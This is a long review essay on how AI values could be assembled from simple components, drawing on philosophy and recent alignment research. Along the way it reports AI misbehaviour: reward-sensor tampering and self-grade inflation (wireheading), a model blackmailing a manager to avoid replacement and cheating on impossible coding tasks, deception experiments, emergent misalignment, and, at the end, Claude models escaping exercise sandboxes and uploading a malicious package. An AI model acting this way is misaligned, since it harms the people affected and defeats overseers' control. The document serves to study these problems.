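A more basic objection applies to any account that builds values out of rewards. Differences in the strength of rewards can explain which desire a person acts on. But an addict's craving may be much stronger than her wish to be free of it, and she can still think that the wish is right and the craving isn't. Her value seems to be a standard for judging her desires, and acting on a stronger desire doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

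Byrnes has a partial answer, because he explains the addict's wish by what the addict thinks other people would admire. This works less well for people who disagree with everyone they admire. He says that rebels usually get their norms from somewhere else, perhaps a film character or a historical figure. That seems right for how teenagers dress, but a woman might decide that all her heroes were wrong about how to treat animals. She might picture a wiser observer approving, but she would have to give this observer the view she had already reached, so she can't have got it from the observer's approval. Byrnes does allow other sources, and thinks sympathy often makes a moral principle appealing. Still, explaining how she came to hold a principle isn't enough to tell whether it improves on her old one.

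Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, treat values as standards from the start. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely instrumental. This definition doesn't cover everything a person cares about. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you check that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in their sense, because it reflects something you want to honour.

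They tried to collect such values from 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed them about how the chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to when making choices of their own. It then listed the person's criteria on a card, which they could edit. The cards included criteria that people who disagree about abortion could accept, such as whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and whether it could help her find people with more life experience.

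The researchers then studied which values people consider wiser than others. One value counts as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, either because the first clarifies what the second was really about or because it balances the second against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

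To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. If some people think A is wiser than B and others think D is wiser than A, then support for A also counts towards D. One card in the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. It rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. So, at least in this case, the method could find experience that most people lack without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

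About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. This is impressive for a subject like abortion. But GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and some participants may have agreed because the stories were well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results.

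The researchers also tested whether values carry over to new situations, and found that participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. They take this as a sign that the values generalise. This seems to conflict with their view that values depend heavily on context, because people should then have preferred cards written for their own scenario. They had picked cards that resembled each participant's own, which would reduce any difference between the two rates.

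### Could standards be a later stage?

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the general case for representing values in this way. They object to systems that record only preferences. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, a list of her preferences is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Such a list also can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from a change of taste. They think principles written in ordinary language are little better, because an AI told to "be helpful" has to guess whether that means giving a student the answers to a take-home exam.

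As an alternative, they propose *thick models of value*, which include some account of what makes something a value and how one value can improve on another. The account is meant to work like a grammar, which limits how people can put a sentence together without deciding what they say. A new value might correct an oversight in an old one or settle a conflict between two others. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can determine when to put honesty before tact. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example, the moral graph, isn't independent support, because all three of its creators also co-wrote the paper.

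Standards of this kind would fit into staged construction as a later stage, because desires must exist before anyone can judge them. To see that respect covers what was good about both honesty and tact, a learner has to understand what it is like to be lied to and to be humiliated, which takes theory of mind. The rule for improvement also describes a series of stages, in which each value keeps what was right about the one before.

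But this stage, unlike the earlier ones, would have to be able to overrule the others. An AI that learned the moral graph would know what 500 Americans consider wise, but it could explain why fairness matters and still follow its strongest reward. If that reward was sympathy, the AI would move Sheri Summers up the waiting list. Byrnes's approval reward might motivate the AI to be fair if it took pride in fairness even when nobody was looking, but the same reward could teach it to look fair to whoever was grading it. Klingefjord and colleagues worked on collecting values and fitting them together, and left training a model to act on them for later.

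## How can many simple aims become one complex value?

Even if a machine acquired every component correctly, something would have to combine them. Petersen's proposal to blend many simple values into a complex one is the fullest philosophical account of how this could work. It must first address a good argument that nothing can learn a final value.

### Learning a goal without a further goal

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came to value its queen. But it will sacrifice the queen to win, so the queen has only instrumental value for it. Winning is its final value. Petersen sets out an argument that no system could learn a final value. If a blow to the head changes what someone wants, they haven't learned anything, even if the change is for the better. Learning requires feedback about errors, and an error is a departure from some standard. So a system that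 corrects a supposedly final value must be judging it by some other standard, and that standard is its real final value. Bostrom reasons this way when he says that a reinforcement learner never gains new final values.

Petersen answers that a final goal can start out vague and a learner can make it more specific. He discusses Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, who stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Perhaps Scrooge gained a new final value, or perhaps he always wanted to be happy and had been wrong about what happiness involved. Petersen is willing to call either of these learning. Bostrom has a similar example of an AI whose goal is to follow whatever instructions are in a sealed envelope. The goal stays the same while the AI's guesses about the instructions improve. Scrooge's case differs because nobody had already written down what would make him happy.

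Petersen judges a more specific goal by *coherence*, or how well an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. He borrows a model that treats seeking coherence as a weighted constraint satisfaction problem, like planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests on how well they would get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. No guest is guaranteed a particular seat, and finding the best arrangement is usually too hard even for a supercomputer, so the planner settles for a good one.

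Suppose Scrooge wants to be happy and believes, with a strength of 3, that hoarding will make him happy and, with a strength of 1, that giving will. Hoarding and giving conflict with a strength of 5. If he hoards and doesn't give, he acts on the first belief and avoids the conflict, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8. Giving without hoarding scores 1 + 5 = 6. After the ghosts' visit, the strengths of his beliefs change to 1 for hoarding and 4 for giving. Hoarding now scores 6 and giving scores 9, so his aim changes from hoarding to giving.

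In this example, happiness looks like the further standard that the puzzle required. Petersen accepts that the regress has to stop somewhere, and suggests that such an agent's one fixed goal is coherence. This seems like a reasonable place to stop, but coherence alone doesn't give an agent anything to want. It also needs some aims to start with, and Petersen wants those to be many and simple.

### Why one signal is not enough

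A frog sees a small dark speck fly past, snaps it up and swallows a metal ball. It may have been trying to catch a fly, or food, or just anything small, dark and moving. If it was the last of these, the frog made no mistake. Petersen, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubts there is a definite answer for a creature this simple. But suppose the frog could also smell, hear well and detect warmth, and moved to another pond when too many of its catches were metal. It would then be much more natural to say it wanted flies.

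Petersen thinks rewards work in the same way. A machine that gets a reward for seeing paperclips could get it by taping a picture of paperclips to its camera. If the reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on a pile, the machine more plausibly has the goal of making paperclips. He suggests that evolution used this method on humans, with separate rewards for eating, sex and looking after children that together led enough people to reproduce. This precedent is not entirely reassuring, since people also use contraception to have sex without reproducing. Petersen notes that the same rewards fit the goal of happiness at least as well as the goal of reproduction, though evolution didn't select for happiness.

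Happiness is also Petersen's main example of a goal for a machine. Yudkowsky warned that an AI rewarded for smiles might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Petersen would add rewards for laughter, people's own reports, cheerful whistling, ecstatic dancing, certain brain scans and a lack of coercion. These would sometimes conflict. Petersen claims only that the AI, in trying to balance them, might come to suspect that one thing lay behind most of them and start to investigate it.

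Extra senses help the frog because a fly is the easiest thing to find that triggers them all. For a powerful AI, though, real happiness may not be the easiest way to trigger all its signals. A drug that left everyone laughing, dancing and reporting bliss would produce nearly everything on Petersen's list. The exception would be the lack of coercion, and the AI might achieve that too by persuading people to ask for the drug. Adding signals makes cheating harder, but how much harder depends on the AI's abilities.

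### Harvard or Columbia?

When the signals conflict, the agent needs some way to trade them off. Petersen illustrates this with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia who had an offer from Harvard. According to a well-known story, a colleague told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact he and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. Petersen imagines that there were only three and makes up the scores:

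| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain sum | With weights 5, 3, 2 | With weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

With the first set of weights, for example, Harvard scores 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67. Columbia narrowly wins on the plain sum, loses if research matters most, and wins easily if culture matters most. Harvard scores 2 points higher than Columbia on both research and comfort but 5 points lower on culture, so it wins only if culture gets less than two sevenths of the total weight. The Raiffas can't use the scores to decide whether culture should get less than that.

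Petersen argues that the right weights can't be arbitrary, because people agonise over such choices and feel that they could get them wrong. He takes this as a sign that the weights serve a complex value, such as happiness. This is weak evidence, since people might also agonise because either choice means giving up something they love. The Raiffas' next step is more helpful. After doing the calculation, they acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. They were checking their weights against feelings that they hadn't managed to put into the scores, and a machine would need some way to make a similar check.

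The way an agent combines its aims matters as much as the weights. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one aim can make up for any loss in another. Suppose an AI scores three plans on pleasure and freedom, and they get (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many people would choose the third, but no weights will make it win. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, and one of the other plans always scores at least 5. Petersen suggests adding rules, such as a penalty that grows steeply when one reward stays too low. If the AI used an unweighted sum but subtracted 7 whenever an aim scored below 3, the balanced plan would win by 8 to 3. Such a penalty might also stop an AI from sacrificing people's freedom for drugged bliss. But the designers would have to choose the threshold and the penalty as well as the weights.

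### Combining values in practice

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a system on several rewards at once, and researchers now use it with language models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single model to follow whatever reward weights appear in the request, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method kept shifting towards the weights the model handled worst. They asked the model which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game from rabbits to bears. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

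One training run took about 9 hours of computing on a graphics chip, while training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took about 102. The model also followed weights on a pair of aims it hadn't trained on. So a language model can learn to strike a compromise that someone else specifies. This is useful, but it doesn't solve the Raiffas' problem, because the user still has to supply the weights.

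Combining values can also damage them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, found that training a model to be more helpful could make it less harmless, and vice versa. They trained for each value separately, penalised overlap between the resulting changes to the model, and then added the changes together. The combined model scored 1.66 for helpfulness and 0.61 for harmlessness, compared with 0.66 and 0.33 without the penalty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that training on a weighted mixture of objectives may fail to find a change that improves all of them.

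Xu and colleagues got better results by keeping the values apart instead of blending them, whereas Petersen wants the learner to find something that the simple aims have in common. Their result doesn't count against him, because they didn't test whether a model would look for anything behind helpfulness and harmlessness, but it doesn't support the more ambitious part of his proposal either.

Another option is to learn the weights from people. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated people in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their two worlds, firefighters must balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The simulated people compared pairs of behaviours, saying which served each value better and which they preferred overall. From these comparisons, the system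 learned what each value meant in practice, grouped people with similar priorities and estimated each group's weights. Its estimates matched about 97% of new comparisons in the firefighting world and 91% in a driving world with three values.

These results are good, but the test was easy because the researchers named the values beforehand and gave every simulated person a fixed set of weights for the method to find. Real people may not have fixed weights, and they make mistakes that a system can't easily tell apart from their desires. The method also produces a separate set of weights for each group, so someone still has to decide what an AI should do when the groups disagree.

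### The recipe problem

Petersen thinks the most obvious difficulty with his proposal is that nobody knows which simple aims, in what mixture, would produce a complex goal that is good for people. He calls this the recipe problem. We can't rely on trial and error to solve it, because he thinks our first failed attempt with a superintelligence would probably be our last.

Practising on weaker systems would help designers with the ingredients that matter at every level of ability. But a mixture that is safe in a weak system can become unsafe in a powerful one, as the calculation with sympathy and approval showed.

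Leaving out an ingredient is worse than getting its weight slightly wrong because, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, an AI would never act on a value it lacked. Petersen's overlapping signals offer some protection. If designers forgot friendship, the AI might still notice that lonely people laugh less and report being less happy. That would give it a reason to help them make friends, though it could lose that reason if it found an easier way to make them laugh.

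### Drifting towards easier goals

An AI that is still working out its goal could settle on one because it is convenient. People do something similar when they decide that grapes they can't reach are probably sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", which means changing our desires to suit our beliefs, the reverse of wishful thinking.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that a learner could do this deliberately. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess without being sure of its goal. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. The agent learns about its goal from a reward signal, but it can also tamper with the sensor that reports the signal.

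Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets the sensor to read +1. A loss followed by a reward of +1 fits only the second goal, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose, and by that standard it has scored 1. The agent can foresee this, so it prefers losing to a neutral result. It still correctly believes that it lost the game, but it has manipulated the evidence about what its goal was.

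Everitt and Hutter's remedy adapts a principle from Armstrong's work on agents with a motive to influence their own values. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it predicts it will see match the rewards that its present beliefs about the goal would lead it to expect. According to those beliefs, a loss has a 1/3 chance of bringing a reward of +1. With the sensor fixed, the agent predicts +1 for certain, so the rule forbids that action. It may still lose honestly, but the expected value of doing so is

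2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

which is worse than a neutral result. The agent can still learn about its goal, because an honest reward can surprise it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk there should change your mind about whether you have any, but merely deciding to look shouldn't. Fixing the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

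They also built a small simulation with 20 possible states, some of which had a faulty sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state whose faulty sensor reported the highest reward regardless of what had happened. Under most settings, the rule left the other agent with only states that had accurate sensors to choose from.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Designers also have to supply a list of possible goals that includes a suitable one, and beliefs about those goals that match the agent's predictions whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the rule works if the match is only approximate. Applying the rule to Petersen's agent raises another problem, because the rule assumes that the evidence is about a true goal. An agent that seeks coherence can revise its aims to fit its beliefs, and giving up on unreachable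 grapes is sometimes sensible. Without some fact about what the agent ought to want, it is hard to tell sensible revisions from merely convenient ones.

Language models provide some evidence of what happens when a learner judges its own success. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models using their own grades as rewards. When summarising news articles, one came to give itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its summaries scored about 0.05 on an outside measure. With outside grading, it reached about 0.20. Training rewarded higher grades, so the increase was expected, but its size depended on the task. Grades were inflated by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 when the task was to tell whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suspect that models inflate their grades more when the task is ambiguous. If so, the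 problem is likely to be worse for happiness, which is much harder to assess than a summary.

### Must coherence lead to anything humane?

For ethics, Petersen hopes to rely on *reflective equilibrium*, a method that many moral philosophers use. They compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise both until the judgments and principles are consistent. Petersen would give a machine basic reactions resembling ours, such as an aversion to violence, and let it search for the principles that best unify them. It might conclude, for example, that violence is justified in self-defence.

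A view can be coherent and still be terrible. *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, discusses someone who starts out convinced that killing at random is a moral duty. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that proper reflection takes in every relevant argument, and that someone still committed to random killing at the end is like a scientist who can't give up creationism. This is a fair defence of a method for humans, nearly all of whom start out opposed to murder, but a machine starts with whatever aims its designers and training have given it.

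Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used simulations to test how much the starting point matters. Each simulated agent began with opinions on some of seven sentences linked by randomly generated arguments, then adjusted its opinions and its theory until they fitted each other. In 2,444 pairs of agents with different starting points, each agent could reach exactly one equilibrium. Both agents reached the same one in 648 pairs (about 27%). In a larger set of pairs, the share whose opinions were compatible rose from 7% to 31%.

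So seeking coherence brings agents closer together. It also eliminates most possible views, since hundreds of starting points typically led to only about 22 outcomes. But every sentence was affirmed in some of those outcomes and denied in others. The sentences had no moral content and the agents never talked to each other, so people might agree more often than these agents did. Discussion may not be enough, though. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a whole community and found it surprisingly difficult to get its members to settle on a small number of equilibria.

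The search for coherence also needs its own weights. Freivogel gave a weight of 0.55 to how well an agent's theory accounts for its opinions, 0.35 to how simple and far-reaching the theory is, and 0.10 to staying faithful to the agent's original opinions. In one example, the agent starts with three common judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop a riot that would kill five, nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. With these weights, the agent adopts the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and then gives up its judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley.

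Freivogel thinks the preference for simple, far-reaching theories brings the agents closer together. But if Yudkowsky is right that human values have no short description, the same preference could lead a machine to discard whatever doesn't fit a simple theory, as the happiness maximizer discards freedom. Designers could reduce this danger by giving more weight to faithfulness, but the machine would then also keep any starting judgments they got wrong.

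## Do language models already have the parts?

Language models learn about desires, feelings and morals all at once. A model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, in which descriptions of children's tantrums, divorce letters and moral philosophy appear in no designed order. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that until recently many people expected moral understanding to require something more deliberate, such as a moral theory written in code or a machine equivalent of how humans learn morals. Zhu and Lazar now think ordinary training has largely solved at least some kinds of moral reasoning. If they are right, some of the stages in plans like Hewson's may be unnecessary.

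### Keeping track of what people believe

Early results on false beliefs looked impressive but fragile. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to familiar stories. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. After changes like this, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person still had the false belief.

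Newer models handle such changes much better, especially if they reason at length before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories using Ullman's kinds of change, in case his stories were in the models' training data. Claude got full marks on ten of fourteen questions with reasoning switched on, but on only four with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, so it seems to have had the relevant knowledge without using it reliably.

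None of the five models they tested got full marks on any of the other four questions. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu will look on the chest. But if the flower is on top of the suitcase, Adu will presumably see it when he walks in. The researchers think the catch is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. They asked only two questions of each kind, and the models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about how often today's models make such mistakes.

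A model could pass these tests without having anything specifically for understanding minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They examined its attention heads, small units that move information from one part of a text to another. They gave the model pairs of stories, such as one in which Alice sees an object move and one in which she looks away, and swapped the output of one head at a time between the two. One group of heads detected that Alice's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

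Many of the same heads also did this for stories about an outdated photograph, and for a Python program in which one variable kept an old copy of a list. Sahin and colleagues extracted a signal from the photograph stories and used it to change the model's answers about beliefs, which worked slightly better than using the signal from the belief stories. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, and they don't rule out some extra machinery for beliefs. In people, by contrast, part of the temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

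This is evidence that a machine doesn't have to follow the human route to this ability. It is also a reason to be cautious about treating the ability as a step towards empathy, since the model handles Alice in much the same way as a variable in a program, which doesn't want anything.

A model may also predict what someone will do without using the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but don't always act in line with their own correct descriptions of someone's state of mind. For example, an assistant might explain that a colleague doesn't know a meeting was cancelled and then write to her as if she did.

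### Judging right and wrong

Zhu and Lazar defend models' moral reasoning against a benchmark on which models had done poorly. For the benchmark, philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote free-form answers to a sample of 100 cases. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair because a sensible answer doesn't mention everything that might matter. When they asked the models to write checklists instead, as the philosophers had, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

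Models clearly know many moral considerations. But a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its checklists and scored only 54% on its free-form answers. If a model this small comes close to the best ones on checklists, that task probably measures how many considerations a model can list more than how well it weighs them.

Language models also usually give reasonable moral verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models 500 short moral questions, such as whether an excuse was good enough. Three leading models matched the majority human answer 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

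The researchers also compared the reasons behind these judgements. When a person or model judged an everyday act to be wrong, they chose which of ten principles it violated, such as honesty, justice or gratitude. The overlap between a person's choices and a model's averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical choices. Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral reasons. This is a fair warning, but two people overlapped by only 0.42, so people disagreed with models only a little more than with each other. Leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69, which may be more worrying, because millions of people could get advice from systems that all emphasise the same principles.

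Wording can also change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which was within the range of models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changing the instructions, such as by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, where people might waver too, but a change in point of view shouldn't change who is at fault.

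Those models were from 2024 and 2025. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that more reasoning removes some of this instability. One bias in Claude Opus 5 fell from about 0.32 with reasoning off to 0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting, where 0 means no bias. Models can also go beyond the options they are given. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5's suggestions for escaping a dilemma averaged 89 out of 100 on a range of ethical criteria, while people's averaged 74.

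A designed order now looks largely unnecessary for the parts of staged construction that involve only knowledge, since models learned about beliefs, feelings and moral considerations from the same text. Whether this amounts to moral competence depends partly on what the term includes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others.

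### Feelings that researchers can turn up and down

Some of what models have learned about emotions affects their behavior. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a concept. They can then add more of that direction while the model runs, which they call steering.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion. Activity along these directions depended on meaning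 and not just on emotional words. For example, it differed between a user who had taken a safe amount of a painkiller and one who had taken a dangerous amount, even though only the number changed.

In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. It blackmailed the manager 22% of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding a little "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, going from strongly suppressing "desperate" to strongly adding it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. In at least one of these cases, the model's written reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation.

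This is good evidence that emotion concepts work as separable parts that affect behaviour. But adding a kind emotion also led the model to encourage a false belief. One user was afraid to paint disasters because he thought his paintings came true. Normally, the model gently suggested that he was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. With more of the "loving" direction, it encouraged him to see his paintings as a gift and to paint hope instead. With less, it corrected him more harshly. Like the father who cancels his daughter's vaccination because he can't bear to see her cry, the model needs something besides warmth to judge whether warmth will help.

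Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. The directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. People normally keep caring about someone after the conversation moves on. A model might do this by drawing on earlier text, but that would work quite differently from a parent's lasting concern for a child.

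They also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other participant's emotions in nearly unrelated directions. This leaves less room than one might expect for concern to arise from shared representations. However, the model uses the same "speaker" directions for itself and for a user, depending on whose turn it is, so the separation is between speaker and listener rather than between Claude and humans.

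Researchers have found similar directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which a program can extract from a short description of a trait. Developers can use them to watch for an unwanted trait, suppress it, or combine several traits. A designer may therefore be able to add or adjust some components separately after training, without controlling the order in which the model learned them.

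### Training a model to treat others like itself

Self-other overlap training tries to install something closer to a motive. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research suggesting that people feel empathy partly because their brains represent themselves and others in similar ways. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model itself wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between its internal activity in the two cases:

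L = (1/n) Σᵢ (selfᵢ − otherᵢ)²

Here selfᵢ and otherᵢ are the values of the same internal number for each prompt, and n is how many numbers are compared. The formula has no term for honesty.

In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table shows how often each model deceived him.

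| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability hardly changed. The models could still say, with at least 95% accuracy, where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, so the training hadn't entirely merged the two points of view. The two larger models became almost completely honest in new scenarios about a treasure hunt and an escape room, but the smallest still deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59% of the escape-room cases.

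Much of this has a simpler explanation than empathy. A model suggesting a room to itself would name the one with the valuable object, so training it to process Bob's request in the same way comes close to teaching it the right answer to the test. The larger models' success in the new scenarios suggests that they learned something broader, but those scenarios also involved telling Bob where something valuable was. The evidence on overlap is also mixed. In Gemma, the researchers' usual measure of overlap didn't improve, and they found an improvement only after switching to different layers.

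Even if the method works, a model could treat others like itself without caring about them. A model that processed your request as its own might recommend what it would choose for itself, which is the mistake the toddler made with the crackers. The burglar, Bob, is also an odd person to practise on, since someone who cared about the owner of the house might reasonably lie to him. The training is valuable because it makes a particular kind of selfish deception less likely, but it doesn't give a model any way to tell whose interests should count.

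### One bad lesson

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set. The result suggests that the model's good conduct doesn't consist of many independent parts, because training that damaged one should then have left the rest alone.

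One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character it is playing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, so any difference in its internal activity came from the description. The differences from four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped far more than chance would produce. So the model had something like a general setting for recklessness before it received any bad training.

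Nadaf then trained the model on bad examples while blocking this reckless setting, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random setting of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless setting to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This result is more convincing than the blocking result, because blocking the setting also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may not have learned anything from the bad examples.

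This can be consistent with Yudkowsky's view that human values have no simple core. The setting can be simple because the model has already learned from text, in great detail, how careful and reckless people behave. The simplicity of the setting therefore reveals little about how complex that learned knowledge is.

Other experiments show that parts of the character can change separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. The usual single misalignment score, based on eight questions, accounted for about 60% of the variation in these behaviours. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure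 code gave a score of zero but still increased discrimination.

Models also differ in how far a bad lesson spreads to other behaviours. In Gemma 4, deception rose sharply while most other behaviours barely changed. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, though this may be because the training method applied to less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

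Honesty is one part that is connected to the others but not identical with them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with an honesty direction taken from the model before the bad training raised its honesty score to 79.4%, above its original level, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. The bad training hadn't erased the model's representation of honesty, and restoring honest behaviour repaired only some of the other damage.

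*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points to a similar middle position. It compared models trained on different harmful subjects and found three shared locations where activity from one model could partly replace activity from another. For now, the models are probably best described as sharing a character whose traits can also vary independently. A designer who adds a component to a language model may therefore also change how the model behaves in every other situation.

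### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

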